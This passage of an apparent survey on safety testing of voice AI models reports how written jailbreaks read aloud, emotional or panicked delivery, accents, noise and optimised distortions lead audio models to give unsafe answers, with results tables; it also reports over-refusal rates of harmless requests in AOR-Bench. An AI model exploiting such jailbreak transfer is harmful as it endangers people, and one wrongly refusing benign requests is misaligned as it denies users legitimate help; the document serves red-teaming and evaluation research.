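| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| InteractiveOmni | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| **Average** | **0.82** | **0.72** | **0.87** | **0.68** | **0.71** | **0.45** | – |

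Written jailbreaks did best on average, and their read-aloud versions matched or beat most of the methods designed for audio. SSJ and Dialogue Attack averaged 0.62, Multi-AudioJail 0.43, Speech Editing 0.23 and VoiceJailbreak 0.04. The AdvBench results were similar, except that SSJ (0.68) scored higher than the read-aloud version of AutoDAN-Turbo (0.63), though still lower than PAP (0.71).

InteractiveOmni is the exception in both collections. Its best audio-specific score on JailbreakBench was about twice its best read-aloud score, so a tester who used only read-aloud jailbreaks would have thought it much safer than it was.

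The two strongest audio-specific methods also need typed text, so an attacker who can only talk can't use them. To see what would work for that attacker, the team prepared written jailbreaks against Qwen3-Omni and played recordings of them to the other four models. PAP averaged 0.71, AutoDAN-Turbo 0.58 and ReNeLLM 0.48, compared with 0.43 for Multi-AudioJail, the best audio-specific method that needs no typing. This comparison may overstate how well read-aloud jailbreaks work. The team chose Qwen3-Omni because it had yielded more than 70 successful prompts, which suggests that they reused only prompts that had already worked once. Even so, Multi-AudioJail scored 0.61 on InteractiveOmni, where the recordings scored at most 0.40. A company that runs a voice-only phone line should still assume that written jailbreaks can reach its model.

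### Failing without refusing

Chen and colleagues also measured the share of answers that contained no stock refusal phrase, which helps to explain the cases where reading aloud weakened a jailbreak. When ReNeLLM was read aloud to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, that share fell only from 98% to 93%, while the harmfulness score fell from 0.62 to 0.36. With PAP on InteractiveOmni, the share fell from 100% to 96% and the score from 0.83 to 0.35.

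So the models still complied and did not refuse much more often, but their answers were less harmful, probably because part of the request was lost in the audio. For ReNeLLM, the team attributes this to formatting, which carries much of the prompt's meaning in writing but which text-to-speech software drops or distorts. Savoldi and colleagues call such answers safe by accident, and better audio understanding could remove this protection.

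For plain JailbreakBench requests, written and spoken versions had almost equal harmfulness scores, even though the phrase count rose from 10% in writing to 26% in speech, which looks like a sizeable safety gap.

### How well divergence predicts the result

Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence by training a classifier to tell spoken states from written ones. If the classifier gives a state a probability s of being spoken, then s ÷ (1 − s) estimates the ratio inside the logarithm. A classifier that can only guess gives s = 0.5 and a divergence of zero. At a divergence of 3.33, the classifier typically gives a spoken state odds of about 28 to 1 of being spoken, which means the model represents the two forms very differently. At 0.02, the odds are 1.02 to 1, and the classifier can barely tell spoken states from written ones.

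| Model and jailbreak | Estimated divergence | Difference the theorem allows | Measured difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM | 3.33 | any | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni, PAP | 2.93 | any | 0.48 |
| InteractiveOmni, AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | any | 0.61 |
| InteractiveOmni, ReNeLLM | 3.28 | any | 0.47 |

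All six rows fit the theorem, but four would have fit it whatever the scores were. The better evidence for the "curse" is that lower divergence went with better transfer. The team made several recordings of each jailbreak and compared the divergence with a transfer score, the read-aloud score divided by the written one. The correlation was −0.96 across the three jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, −0.94 on the 7B version, and −0.96 for PAP across the four open models.

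Those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Changing the voice, the speed or the text-to-speech program made little difference to PAP on the Qwen models, with scores on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B staying between 0.84 and 0.88. The recordings of each jailbreak therefore cluster tightly, so each of the first two correlations effectively compares three clusters. The third compares three models from the Qwen family with InteractiveOmni, the one model where PAP transferred badly. Two well-separated clusters are enough to produce a correlation near −1, regardless of why they differ. InteractiveOmni may differ from the Qwen models in other ways that matter, including how well it understands speech in general.

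The pattern also breaks slightly when both the model and the jailbreak differ. PAP on InteractiveOmni had a lower divergence than ReNeLLM on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (2.93 against 3.33), yet it kept only 42% of its written score when read aloud, while ReNeLLM kept 58%. Divergence seems to be a useful rough indicator, but testers can't yet use it to predict how much of a written jailbreak's effect will survive.

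### Where the theorem and the evidence part company

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A small divergence guarantees similar behaviour in speech and writing, but a large one guarantees neither similar nor different behaviour. For example, ReNeLLM on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had a divergence far above 2, yet its read-aloud score of 0.36 was still nine times the model's score for plain spoken requests. A developer therefore can't argue that a voice model is protected because it represents speech differently from text.

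The estimates may also be too low. According to an earlier version of the paper, the team compressed each state to 15 numbers, then trained a logistic regression classifier, which separates the two groups with a single flat boundary. Both choices make the estimate more stable, but compression can hide differences between distributions and cannot add them, and a flat boundary misses differences with more complicated shapes. The theorem uses the divergence of the full states. If that is 0.2 for PAP on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B instead of 0.02, the allowed difference grows from 0.10 to 0.32.

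A related problem is that the proof assumes the answer depends on the request only through the state z. A language model can use the whole input to generate each word of its answer, so a state taken from one point in one layer may leave out something that affects the answer.

The theorem is about the probability of an unsafe answer, but the harmfulness scores are not probabilities. An average of 0.84 could mean that 84% of the answers were fully harmful or that nearly all of them were mostly harmful. The same limit would still apply to average harmfulness if the score depended on the answer alone, because the proof requires only a quantity between 0 and 1. If the judge also considers the request, the limit is only approximate.

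Finally, the theorem covers the overall rate, not the outcome of each request. Request A could produce the same state in speech that request B produces in writing, and B could produce the same state in speech that A produces in writing. The divergence would then be zero and the two rates would be equal, but the outcomes for A and B could be swapped. A tester who needs to know which requests fail in speech still has to compare the spoken and written versions of each one.

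### Refusals should carry over as well

The proof applies to safe answers as well as unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues derive as a corollary that if a model gives unsafe answers to at most a share e of written requests, and the divergence between speech and text is at most d, then its unsafe rate in speech is at most e + √(d/2). A close match between speech and text therefore preserves refusals too, which fits their finding that plain requests scored about the same in both forms.

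An older study of images supports the idea that a model can fail to refuse harmful requests when its internal states for another type of input don't closely match those for text. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave three models harmful images and written captions of them. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a harmful response to 86.9% of the captions about guns but only 5.7% of the gun images. The internal states for images and text differed in the layers where refusals arise. Training models to bring those states closer together made the text safeguards begin to work on images, without any safety training on images. The models are old and the study tested images rather than speech, but the mechanism is the one the corollary describes.

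Chen and colleagues ran a small test with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal states to flag harmful requests. They trained the probes on text only and then applied them to speech. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the better type of probe scored 0.85 on text and 0.81 on speech. Its score fell from 0.86 to 0.73 on Qwen3-Omni and from 0.85 to 0.69 on InteractiveOmni. The results suggest that a text-trained safeguard loses some accuracy on speech even on a model where jailbreaks transfer well, although a probe recognising harm does not mean that the model would refuse.

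"Curse" is therefore a one-sided name. A closer match between a model's text and speech representations makes its behaviour in speech more like its behaviour in writing, which can make it safer or less safe. LLaMA-Omni, which has a large safety gap between text and speech on plain requests, would presumably become safer in speech. A model that resists plain requests in both forms but gives way to written jailbreaks could become more vulnerable to those jailbreaks when they are spoken.

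The corollary is too weak to certify a product as safe. With a divergence of 0.02, the lowest estimate in the study, a model that is unsafe on 3% of written requests could be unsafe on up to 13% of spoken ones. Guaranteeing a gap of at most two percentage points would require a divergence of at most 0.0008. Measuring the unsafe rates directly is easier and gives stronger evidence.

### Read-aloud jailbreaks as a baseline

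A voice test that includes jailbreaks should include written ones read aloud. These take little effort to make, and each has an exact written counterpart. The best read-aloud jailbreak also beat the best method designed for audio on four of the five models that Chen and colleagues tested. A developer who reports results only for plain spoken requests, or only for audio-specific attacks, could miss the product's largest weakness.

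The way testers choose jailbreaks can bias a comparison between writing and speech. If they use an automated search to find prompts that work in writing and then record those prompts, the written versions have an advantage, because some of them succeeded partly by luck and would do worse on any second trial. Testers can remove this advantage by sending the finished prompts again in writing when they send the recordings.

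Comparing jailbreaks in text and speech requires more than one jailbreak method, because the results can vary by method. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM's success rate was much lower in speech than in text, while PAP's did not drop. If a jailbreak relies on layout or symbols, its success rate in speech may be low only because the text-to-speech software lost them, so these recordings need a comprehension check, as all recordings do.

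Written jailbreaks need to be tested separately on the live product. *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that written jailbreaks read aloud to the ChatGPT app succeeded less often than questions spoken without a jailbreak, partly because the recordings averaged nearly three minutes and a pause could make the app reply early. The app was probably still a cascade, and even in a cascade a written jailbreak carries over only if the whole transcript reaches the text model. A full-duplex model that waits through pauses may hear the entire recording.

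Testing a model with read-aloud jailbreaks is a minimum and doesn't replace testing it with attacks that change the sound. Feng and colleagues, who cite the Oxford work, compared both kinds of attack on ten open models. Plain spoken requests succeeded 7.1% of the time, text-style jailbreaks read aloud 17.6%, and requests recast as role-play 37.6%. Trying each plain request in up to 20 versions, with changes of voice, delivery and language, succeeded for 45.8% of requests. These results show that a model can resist most text-style jailbreaks in speech and still fail often when an attacker varies the recording. They don't show that changing the voice works better for the same effort, because that method allowed up to 20 tries per request and the others allowed one.

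Testers should also repeat the read-aloud set whenever a developer upgrades the audio side of a model, even if the text model stays the same. InteractiveOmni scored 0.83 on written PAP prompts and 0.35 on the recordings. If Chen and colleagues are right, a new version that understood speech as well as text would score closer to 0.83 on the recordings, unless the developer had also made the text model more resistant.

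## Testing changes in how the words are spoken

A delivery test keeps the wording of a request the same and changes how someone says it, whereas a read-aloud jailbreak changes only the wording. Delivery includes emotion, speed, pitch, accent, and the speaker's apparent age or sex. If a model refuses a request spoken calmly but answers the same words spoken fearfully, its refusals depend partly on delivery.

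A test that compares written requests with the same requests in a single neutral voice would miss safety failures that depend on how the words are spoken. In July 2026, Qian and Li reported putting 95 harmful requests to Qwen2-Audio, a small open model from 2024. The model gave unsafe answers to four requests when they were written and four when they were spoken in a neutral synthetic voice, so the safety gap between text and neutral speech was zero. When the requests were spoken in a panicked voice, it gave unsafe answers to 38.

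### How to isolate delivery

Each request needs a neutral recording to compare with the altered ones. The same speaker or synthetic voice should make all of them, and each altered recording should ideally differ from the neutral one in only one feature. Speed is fairly easy to vary alone, but emotion involves several features. Frightened people, for example, tend to change their speed, pitch and loudness together. A tester can let all of these change to find out whether fear weakens refusals, but cannot tell from that test which of them mattered.

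Listeners should confirm that the recordings sound as intended, because a model that ignores a badly acted emotion will look robust. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept an emotional recording only if at least three annotators agreed on both the emotion and its intensity. Emotion is hard to convey even with care. Annotators checking recordings for Wang and colleagues recognised the intended emotion in 91.2% of clips, compared with 98.0% for slurred speech.

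Testers should check separately whether the model understands the words in each delivery, because strong emotion or an unfamiliar accent can make speech harder to recognise. They should also record harmless requests in each delivery to see whether the model refuses more often when people sound upset or foreign.

### The July 2026 study of delivery

Qian and Li took requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and had one text-to-speech system read each in six styles: neutral, panicked, angry, commanding, fast and whispered. With one attempt per recording, Qwen2-Audio gave 4 unsafe answers in the neutral style, 38 in the panicked style, and between 28 and 35 in each of the other four. Even if all four requests that succeeded in the neutral voice failed in the panicked one, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value below 0.000001, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to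 chance.

They then separated the effects of an emotional voice and emotional wording. To vary the wording, they added urgency, anger or authority to the text without changing the request. All four combinations of voice and wording in the table were spoken.

| Requests with an unsafe answer, out of 95 | Plain wording | Emotional wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat voice** | 4 | 11 |
| **Emotional voice** | 44 | 48 |

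The voice appears to matter much more than the wording, but 44 and 11 are not directly comparable. The 44 are requests for which at least one of the six recordings succeeded, and Qian and Li don't report how many attempts the emotional wording had. The single styles are a safer comparison because each had one attempt per request. Each of the five non-neutral styles got at least 28 unsafe answers, well over twice as many as the emotional wording. Adding emotional wording to an emotional voice got unsafe answers to only four more requests, which could be chance (p = 0.13).

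Qian and Li couldn't make their usual female voice low enough for the commanding style, so they used a male one. The results for that style may therefore partly reflect the change of speaker. The other five styles still got unsafe answers to 40 of the 95 requests, so the main result doesn't depend on that change.

The other styles have a smaller confound, because each changed several acoustic properties together. These styles weakened Qwen2-Audio's refusals, but the results don't show whether pitch, speed or something else was responsible. Qian and Li also acknowledge that the model may have recognised some styles less well than others, which would probably have lowered the rates for those styles.

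When three people each read 20 requests in a panicked voice, 25 of the 60 recordings got an unsafe answer, close to the rate for panicked synthetic speech. But Qian and Li give no result for the same people reading calmly, so the unsafe answers could reflect the choice of requests or the sound of human recordings as well as the panic.

### Six attempts on GPT-4o

GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 15 of the 95 requests (15.8%) in at least one of the six styles. Qian and Li compare this with 1.5% in writing and 2.1% in a neutral voice, but those two rates come from one attempt per request, while the 15.8% comes from six.

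Six attempts would raise the rate even if delivery had no effect. At the neutral rate of 2.1% per attempt, six independent attempts would succeed at least once for about 12% of requests, or about 11 of the 95, and six real attempts would probably succeed for fewer. The observed 15 requests are not far above 11, and the neutral rate is based on about two unsafe answers, so the GPT-4o result is weak evidence for an effect of delivery. For Qwen2-Audio, the same calculation gives at most about 22 requests, half the 44 that Qian and Li found. The results for single styles on that model don't need this correction.

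A better control would be six neutral recordings of each request, with small natural differences between them. Comparing their results with those of the six styles would show how much delivery adds beyond repeated attempts. Qian and Li also report pooled success rates of 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 39.8% for SALMONN, both older models. The Gemini figure needs the same control, because its single-attempt rates of 2.3% to 3.4% could reach almost 19% over six attempts.

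### What changed inside Qwen2-Audio

Qian and Li looked for a cause by examining Qwen2-Audio's internal activations on a separate set of 200 examples. They calculated the average activation for refusals in one layer and compared other activations with it using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.65 when the delivery became emotional.

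A similar change appeared along the model's refusal direction. Neutral recordings had an average position of +0.42, on the side associated with refusing. The averages were −0.31 for panicked speech, −0.24 for commanding speech and −0.18 for fast speech. This fits the idea that delivery weakens refusal, although the positions don't exactly predict how many unsafe answers each style gets. Commanding speech was further from refusal than fast speech but got slightly fewer unsafe answers, 29 against 32.

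To test whether such changes affect the answers, researchers searched the model's 784 attention heads, which control how it draws on different parts of its input. They scored each head by multiplying two measures: how well its activations separated harmful answers from refusals, and how much a panicked voice shifted those activations. They used 60% of the examples to choose the highest-scoring head and the other 40% to test it. When they replaced its activations with ones from harmless input, the model gave fewer harmful answers. Random replacements made little difference, and mixing the original and replacement activations had an intermediate effect.

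This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation alone, but Qian and Li call it exploratory and don't publish the rates. Safety training may have included little emotional speech, so the model treats it as unfamiliar. Or the model may respond to apparent distress by helping immediately. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one model.

### A second study with very different results

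For "Emotional Damage", published at the speech conference ICASSP in 2026, Feng and colleagues converted all 520 AdvBench requests to speech in a neutral tone and in five emotions, each at three intensities. They kept the speaker's characteristics fixed and produced 8,320 recordings. They played these to ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, eight of them small open models. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was unsafe.

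| Unsafe answers (%) | Written | Neutral voice | Lowest to highest of five emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1–0.4 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.4–1.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.2–2.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.0–3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3 | 3.1 | 2.8–4.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 3.1–8.0 |
| SpeechGPT | 19.0 | 17.5 | 12.8–16.3 |
| SALMONN 7B | 23.7 | 34.2 | 21.7–32.2 |
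| Typhoon-audio | 45.2 | 64.0 | 67.5–71.8 |
| SALMONN 13B | 48.5 | 72.9 | 70.8–81.0 |

Emotion had a clear effect on some models. MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of neutral recordings and to 16.9% of those with one emotion at high intensity. But for the five safest models in the table, the unsafe rate for each emotion, averaged over the three intensities, stayed within two percentage points of the neutral rate. SALMONN 7B and SpeechGPT were less safe when the speaker sounded neutral than when the speaker expressed any emotion. The most dangerous emotion varied between models.

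Feng and colleagues also conclude that medium intensity often poses the greatest risk. For each of ten models, they compared the three intensities of the emotion with the highest unsafe rate. Medium was worst for five models, low for two and high for two, and the tenth had the same rate at all three. Chance alone would make medium the worst for about three models, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

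The most important disagreement is over Qwen2-Audio. Feng and colleagues got unsafe answers to 1.5% of fearful recordings and 1.2% of angry ones, while Qian and Li got unsafe answers to 40.0% of panicked recordings and 36.8% of angry ones. Both teams used requests from AdvBench, and their results for a neutral voice were within three percentage points of each other.

Different judges can't explain a gap this large. In the study by Feng and colleagues, about 94% of Qwen2-Audio's answers to fearful recordings contained a stock refusal phrase, which left few answers that a stricter judge could call unsafe. The teams used different text-to-speech systems, and Feng and colleagues added a typed instruction to respond to the speech, which may have affected the model's refusals. Qian and Li also used requests from HarmBench. Running both sets of recordings through the model with identical settings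 would show whether the sound or the setup caused the difference, but Qian and Li have not released their recordings, to limit misuse.

Until someone reproduces the larger effect, testers should treat it as a warning that delivery can matter a great deal, not as an estimate of how much it usually matters. Neither study covers the models most people talk to in late 2026.

### Accent and language

An accent changes only how the words are spoken, but a translation also changes the words themselves. A fair test of language therefore compares spoken and written versions within each language. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) made this comparison in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* and found that German requests succeeded 12.3% of the time in speech and 3.9% in writing. They suggest that the models lacked safety training on audio.

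Savoldi and colleagues found a similar interaction in newer models and with human voices. Moving the harmful content from text to speech raised the odds of an unsafe or borderline answer in English, and it raised them 1.7 to 1.9 times as much in German, Italian and Spanish. The figure for French was 1.3, which is compatible with no difference from English. So typed requests in another language are not enough to test how a model will respond to callers who speak it.

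The evidence on accents differs between synthetic speech and real speakers. According to the survey by Feng and colleagues, Roh and colleagues found that speech with synthetic non-native accents got more unsafe answers than speech with native accents. Savoldi and colleagues compared native and non-native English speakers and found negligible or statistically insignificant differences in five of eight models. Gemma 4 and Voxtral treated non-native speakers slightly worse. GPT-Realtime-2 had the largest difference, mainly because it misunderstood non-native speakers more often and gave them irrelevant answers.

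Savoldi and colleagues measured these differences on a scale running from safe, through accidentally safe and borderline, to unsafe. For GPT-Realtime-2, the effect size was 0.35, which means that in a random pair of answers, one to a native speaker and one to a non-native speaker, the non-native speaker was 35 percentage points more likely to get the worse answer than the better one. This shows that the model served non-native speakers worse, but it shows little about whether a foreign accent makes the model easier to misuse.

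One weakness in the comparison between native and non-native speakers is that each volunteer recorded a different set of about 30 to 40 requests, so the two groups asked for different things. Having every speaker read the same requests would remove this problem, but each would have to read more harmful material aloud.

### Sex and age

For most models, the speaker's sex made little difference to the answers. Savoldi and colleagues found significant differences in only two of eight models. GPT-Realtime-2 gave slightly worse answers to men, and Phi-4-Multimodal gave slightly worse answers to women. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that see and hear what their user does, put 290 requests in five synthetic voices, including two children's voices. It found no statistically reliable difference by age or sex, but with only two male voices, it couldn't separate the effect of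 sex from that of a particular voice.

Over-refusal varies more. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on requests that sound harmful on their own but are harmless given the background sound, such as the noise of an emergency. Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 49.8% of these requests in male voices and 41.8% in female voices, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 48.1% and 41.7%. Emotion mattered less. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused between 65.8% and 68.5% of requests in neutral, happy and fearful voices, and Qwen3-Omni refused between 44.5% and 49.8%.

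Yang and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models. For instance, faster speech made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse more often and MiMo-V2-Omni refuse less often. They suggest that current models may not perceive fine differences in sound well enough to respond to them, and that the effects could become clearer as models improve.

### Why OpenAI found stable behaviour

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's refusals did not vary overall across 27 voices, while Qian and Li concluded that the way a request is spoken can weaken refusals. Both findings can be true because OpenAI varied who was speaking, while Qian and Li mostly varied the speaker's mood. A model could treat a Scottish man and an Indian woman alike when both sound calm but respond differently when either sounds panicked.

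The two tests also counted success differently. OpenAI looked for differences in average behaviour, while Qian and Li counted a request as a success if any of six recordings worked. Suppose one voice gets unsafe answers to requests A and B, and another gets them to C and D. The two voices have the same success rate, but someone who tries both gets unsafe answers to all four requests. Stable averages are therefore compatible with the high success rate that Feng and colleagues found when they allowed up to 20 versions of each request.

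Another possibility is that the way people speak has little effect on GPT-4o's responses. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that voice models rely mainly on words to judge emotion and perform close to chance when only the sound conveys it. A model that doesn't use tone would behave consistently across voices. But sound may still affect a model that can't name the emotion, since unfamiliar speech could make the model's refusals less reliable even if it doesn't recognise the emotion as fear.

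A tester could settle most of this by recording each request in many voices, with every voice reading it both calmly and in a panic, and playing the recordings to a single version of GPT-4o with equal numbers of attempts. If panic raised the unsafe rate within each voice while the rates for calm speech were similar across voices, both findings would hold. If six calm recordings succeeded as often as six varied ones, Qian and Li's result for GPT-4o would be due to repetition. OpenAI's result would also need an uncertainty interval.

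### Who bears the difference

People can't choose their accent and often can't control whether they sound afraid. If a model's safety varies with delivery, it will refuse more harmless requests from some speakers, protect others less from harmful answers, and misunderstand a third group. An overall attack success rate can hide all three problems.

Weaker protection could matter most for people in distress. In Qian and Li's test, the six styles together got unsafe answers to 10 of 15 requests about self-harm, the highest share of any category, and to 4 of 14 requests involving hate speech. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to test self-harm requests in distressed voices, because a product that handles these requests well in a neutral voice may not do so for the people most likely to make them.

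Models should sometimes respond differently to different speakers. A child's voice should affect whether a model answers a question about power tools, but accent and sex should not. Anger can matter too. Wang and colleagues had an agitated speaker ask harmless questions about dangerous tools, such as a freshly sharpened knife, and no voice model recognised the risk in more than 20.0% of its answers. Gemini 3 Pro recognised it in 32.0% of its answers, even with a written note about the speaker's anger. Testers therefore need to decide in advance which features of a voice should change an answer, or they may mistake useful caution for bias and count a model as fair when it ignores signs of risk.

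Models also treat speakers unfairly in ways other than refusing requests. Wang and colleagues had two voices read the same description of a candidate and asked models to choose one. The models stayed neutral in 2.8% of comparisons, and in 14.3% when the question offered a neutral option. Forcing a choice therefore caused some of the apparent bias, but even with a neutral option, the models usually chose one voice without any relevant reason.

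Filtering the recordings used in a test can exclude speakers the test is meant to protect. Wang and colleagues removed recordings that exceeded a limit on transcription errors, which cut 9.2% of clips in African English and 6.8% in Indian English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% across varieties of Chinese. The filter makes failures easier to interpret, but it removes recordings that a voice model might also struggle with. A fairness test should report results both with and without those recordings.

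An overall average can hide poor service to a small group. If 5% of callers have an accent that leads a model to refuse 30% of their harmless requests, and it refuses 10% of everyone else's, the overall benign refusal rate would be 11%, and most buyers would see nothing wrong. Testers need to publish rates of unsafe answers, benign refusals and misunderstandings for each group, with several speakers in every group so that one unusual voice doesn't skew the group's results.

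Finding those speakers is difficult. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed the volunteers who recorded requests for them, and 61.5% said they were uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves reading harmful content. Many feared that someone would recognise their voice, and only half of the volunteers agreed to let the team publish their recordings. The comparison of native and non-native speakers used all the recordings, including the unpublished ones, so outsiders can't check the result or repeat it on newer models.

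## Testing altered sound, interruptions and other voices

When someone calls a voice assistant from a car, traffic noise can drown out some of their words, the phone line compresses the audio, and voices from the radio or a passenger may overlap with theirs. The caller may also interrupt the assistant. A test that plays one clean recording and waits for one answer includes none of these conditions. OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o became less safe with noise, echo and interruptions but gave no rates, so most of the available figures come from researchers who tested older open models.

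### Noise, echo, compression and speed

In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, a NeurIPS paper, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) turned 4,700 harmful requests into synthetic speech and made 20 altered copies of each, changing one property at a time. They counted an attack as successful if the guard model Llama Guard 3 classified the answer as harmful and the answer was longer than 50 words. The table gives results for the 2,497 most openly harmful requests. To save money, the team tested GPT-4o-Audio on only 262 of these.

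| | Attack success rate, unaltered (%) | Crowd noise (points) | Machine noise (points) | White noise (points) | Slower (points) | Faster (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5 | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +2.8 | −2.6 |
| SALMONN 7B | 31.4 | +16.1 | +20.3 | +7.0 | +13.3 | +14.3 |
| SALMONN 13B | 31.3 | +27.6 | +28.6 | +22.3 | +16.8 | −22.9 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2 | +1.9 | −1.1 | −4.3 | +1.6 | −2.2 |
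| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8 | −7.7 | −6.1 | −4.6 | −4.4 | +1.1 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1 | −6.5 | −5.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6 | −1.6 | −2.2 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7 | +4.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +2.2 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7 | +0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +1.5 |

Noise made both sizes of SALMONN much less safe and made Qwen2-Audio look safer. Qwen2-Audio may have missed some of the words, but the team didn't check comprehension. Mishearing does not explain SALMONN's drop in safety well. Most of the other models changed by a point or two, which could be chance.

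The results for faster speech are harder to interpret. The rates for the two sizes of SALMONN moved in opposite directions, and the smaller model's rate fell by 4.2 points on the less openly harmful requests instead of rising. That measurement needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

No single change had much effect on GPT-4o-Audio. Its highest success rate in the table, 2.2%, is about six of 262 requests, compared with about two for the unaltered recordings. But when Cheng and colleagues tried 32 combinations of changes on each request, at least one combination worked for 8.4% of requests. Repetition alone could explain that increase. With a 0.7% chance per attempt, 32 independent attempts would succeed at least once for about 20% of requests. The same procedure raised Qwen2-Audio's rate from 13.3% to 48.8% and SALMONN 7B's from 31.6% to 85.1%. None of these tests had a control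 that repeated the unaltered recordings 32 times.

None of these figures covers echo or compression. Feng and colleagues tested both on ten open models, along with changes to speed, pitch and noise. At least one processed version succeeded for 22.3% of requests, compared with 7.1% for a single plain recording. They pooled all the changes, so the result doesn't show how much echo or compression contributed. It too doesn't separate the effect of processing from that of extra attempts.

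Testers can borrow realistic conditions from *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a customer service benchmark that simulated phone calls to voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Its realistic calls combined phone-line compression with street or indoor noise, sudden sounds such as a barking dog, short dropouts, and muffling as the caller moved away from the microphone. They also included varied accents and interruptions. The agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks in clean calls and 26% to 38% in realistic ones.

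On retail tasks, noise and poor line quality alone lowered the completion rate of OpenAI's agent by four percentage points, while the full set of realistic conditions lowered it by 26. These were failures to complete ordinary tasks, so they are not evidence about refusals, but they show why a test should combine conditions as well as vary them one at a time.

For a matched test, the tester should add noise to copies of the clean recordings, so the voice and words stay the same. As with delivery, every condition needs its own comprehension check and harmless requests. The tester should also make some calls through the actual phone or app, because its noise-removal software changes the sound too. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *RSA-Bench* that audio models are highly sensitive to the distortions such software introduces.

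### Distortions chosen by a search

An attacker can also search for the ordinary distortion that works best on a particular recording. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called AJailBench to measure this, using 1,495 written jailbreaks converted to speech in 118 synthetic voices. In clean speech, GPT-4o-Audio violated the content policy in 35.0% of its answers, compared with 49.6% for its text counterpart. LLaMA-Omni violated it more often in speech (74.7%) than in text (65.8%).

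The team then used software to search for the mix of distortions that moved each answer furthest from a refusal. They limited the distortions so that people could still understand the words. The table compares the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase, which the team reported as the attack success rate, with the share that GPT-4o judged to violate policy.

| | No refusal phrase, clean (%) | No refusal phrase, distorted (%) | Policy violation, clean (%) | Policy violation, distorted (%) |
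|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 35.6 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1 | 52.6 | 66.4 | 53.7 |
| DiVA | 58.0 | 67.4 | 58.0 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1 | 73.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 23.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 24.9 |

All five models used stock refusal phrases less often, but they also violated policy less often. Song and colleagues conclude in their abstract, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, that small distortions can significantly reduce safety. The table supports that conclusion only if an answer without a refusal phrase is unsafe. The search aimed at answers that didn't resemble refusals, so it was bound to make those phrases less common. The answers also became less relevant to the requests, which suggests that the models misunderstood more requests.

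These results may still include some real harm, since Gemini's average on a separate five-point harmfulness scale rose from 3.1 to 3.4. The fall in policy violations is also uncertain. The clean violation rates are identical to those for the full benchmark, but the clean refusal-phrase rates are not, so the comparison may mix different sets of recordings. Anyone who repeats this kind of search should judge the harm in every answer and give the clean recordings as many attempts as the distorted ones.

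### Noise computed against a known model

Computed noise, unlike traffic noise, is tailored to one particular model. An attacker with white-box access designs it to push that model towards complying, and it can be too faint for a person to notice.

This works well on open models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Peri and colleagues that reported 90% success with full access to the model and 10% without it. Most attackers lack that access to a commercial product. A sound designed for one model may fail on another, and the effect on closed products remains uncertain. The effect of playing the sound through a loudspeaker is also uncertain, because the room, microphone and any noise removal alter it. Feng and colleagues describe research on making such sounds survive these changes, but their own experiments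 don't test playback.

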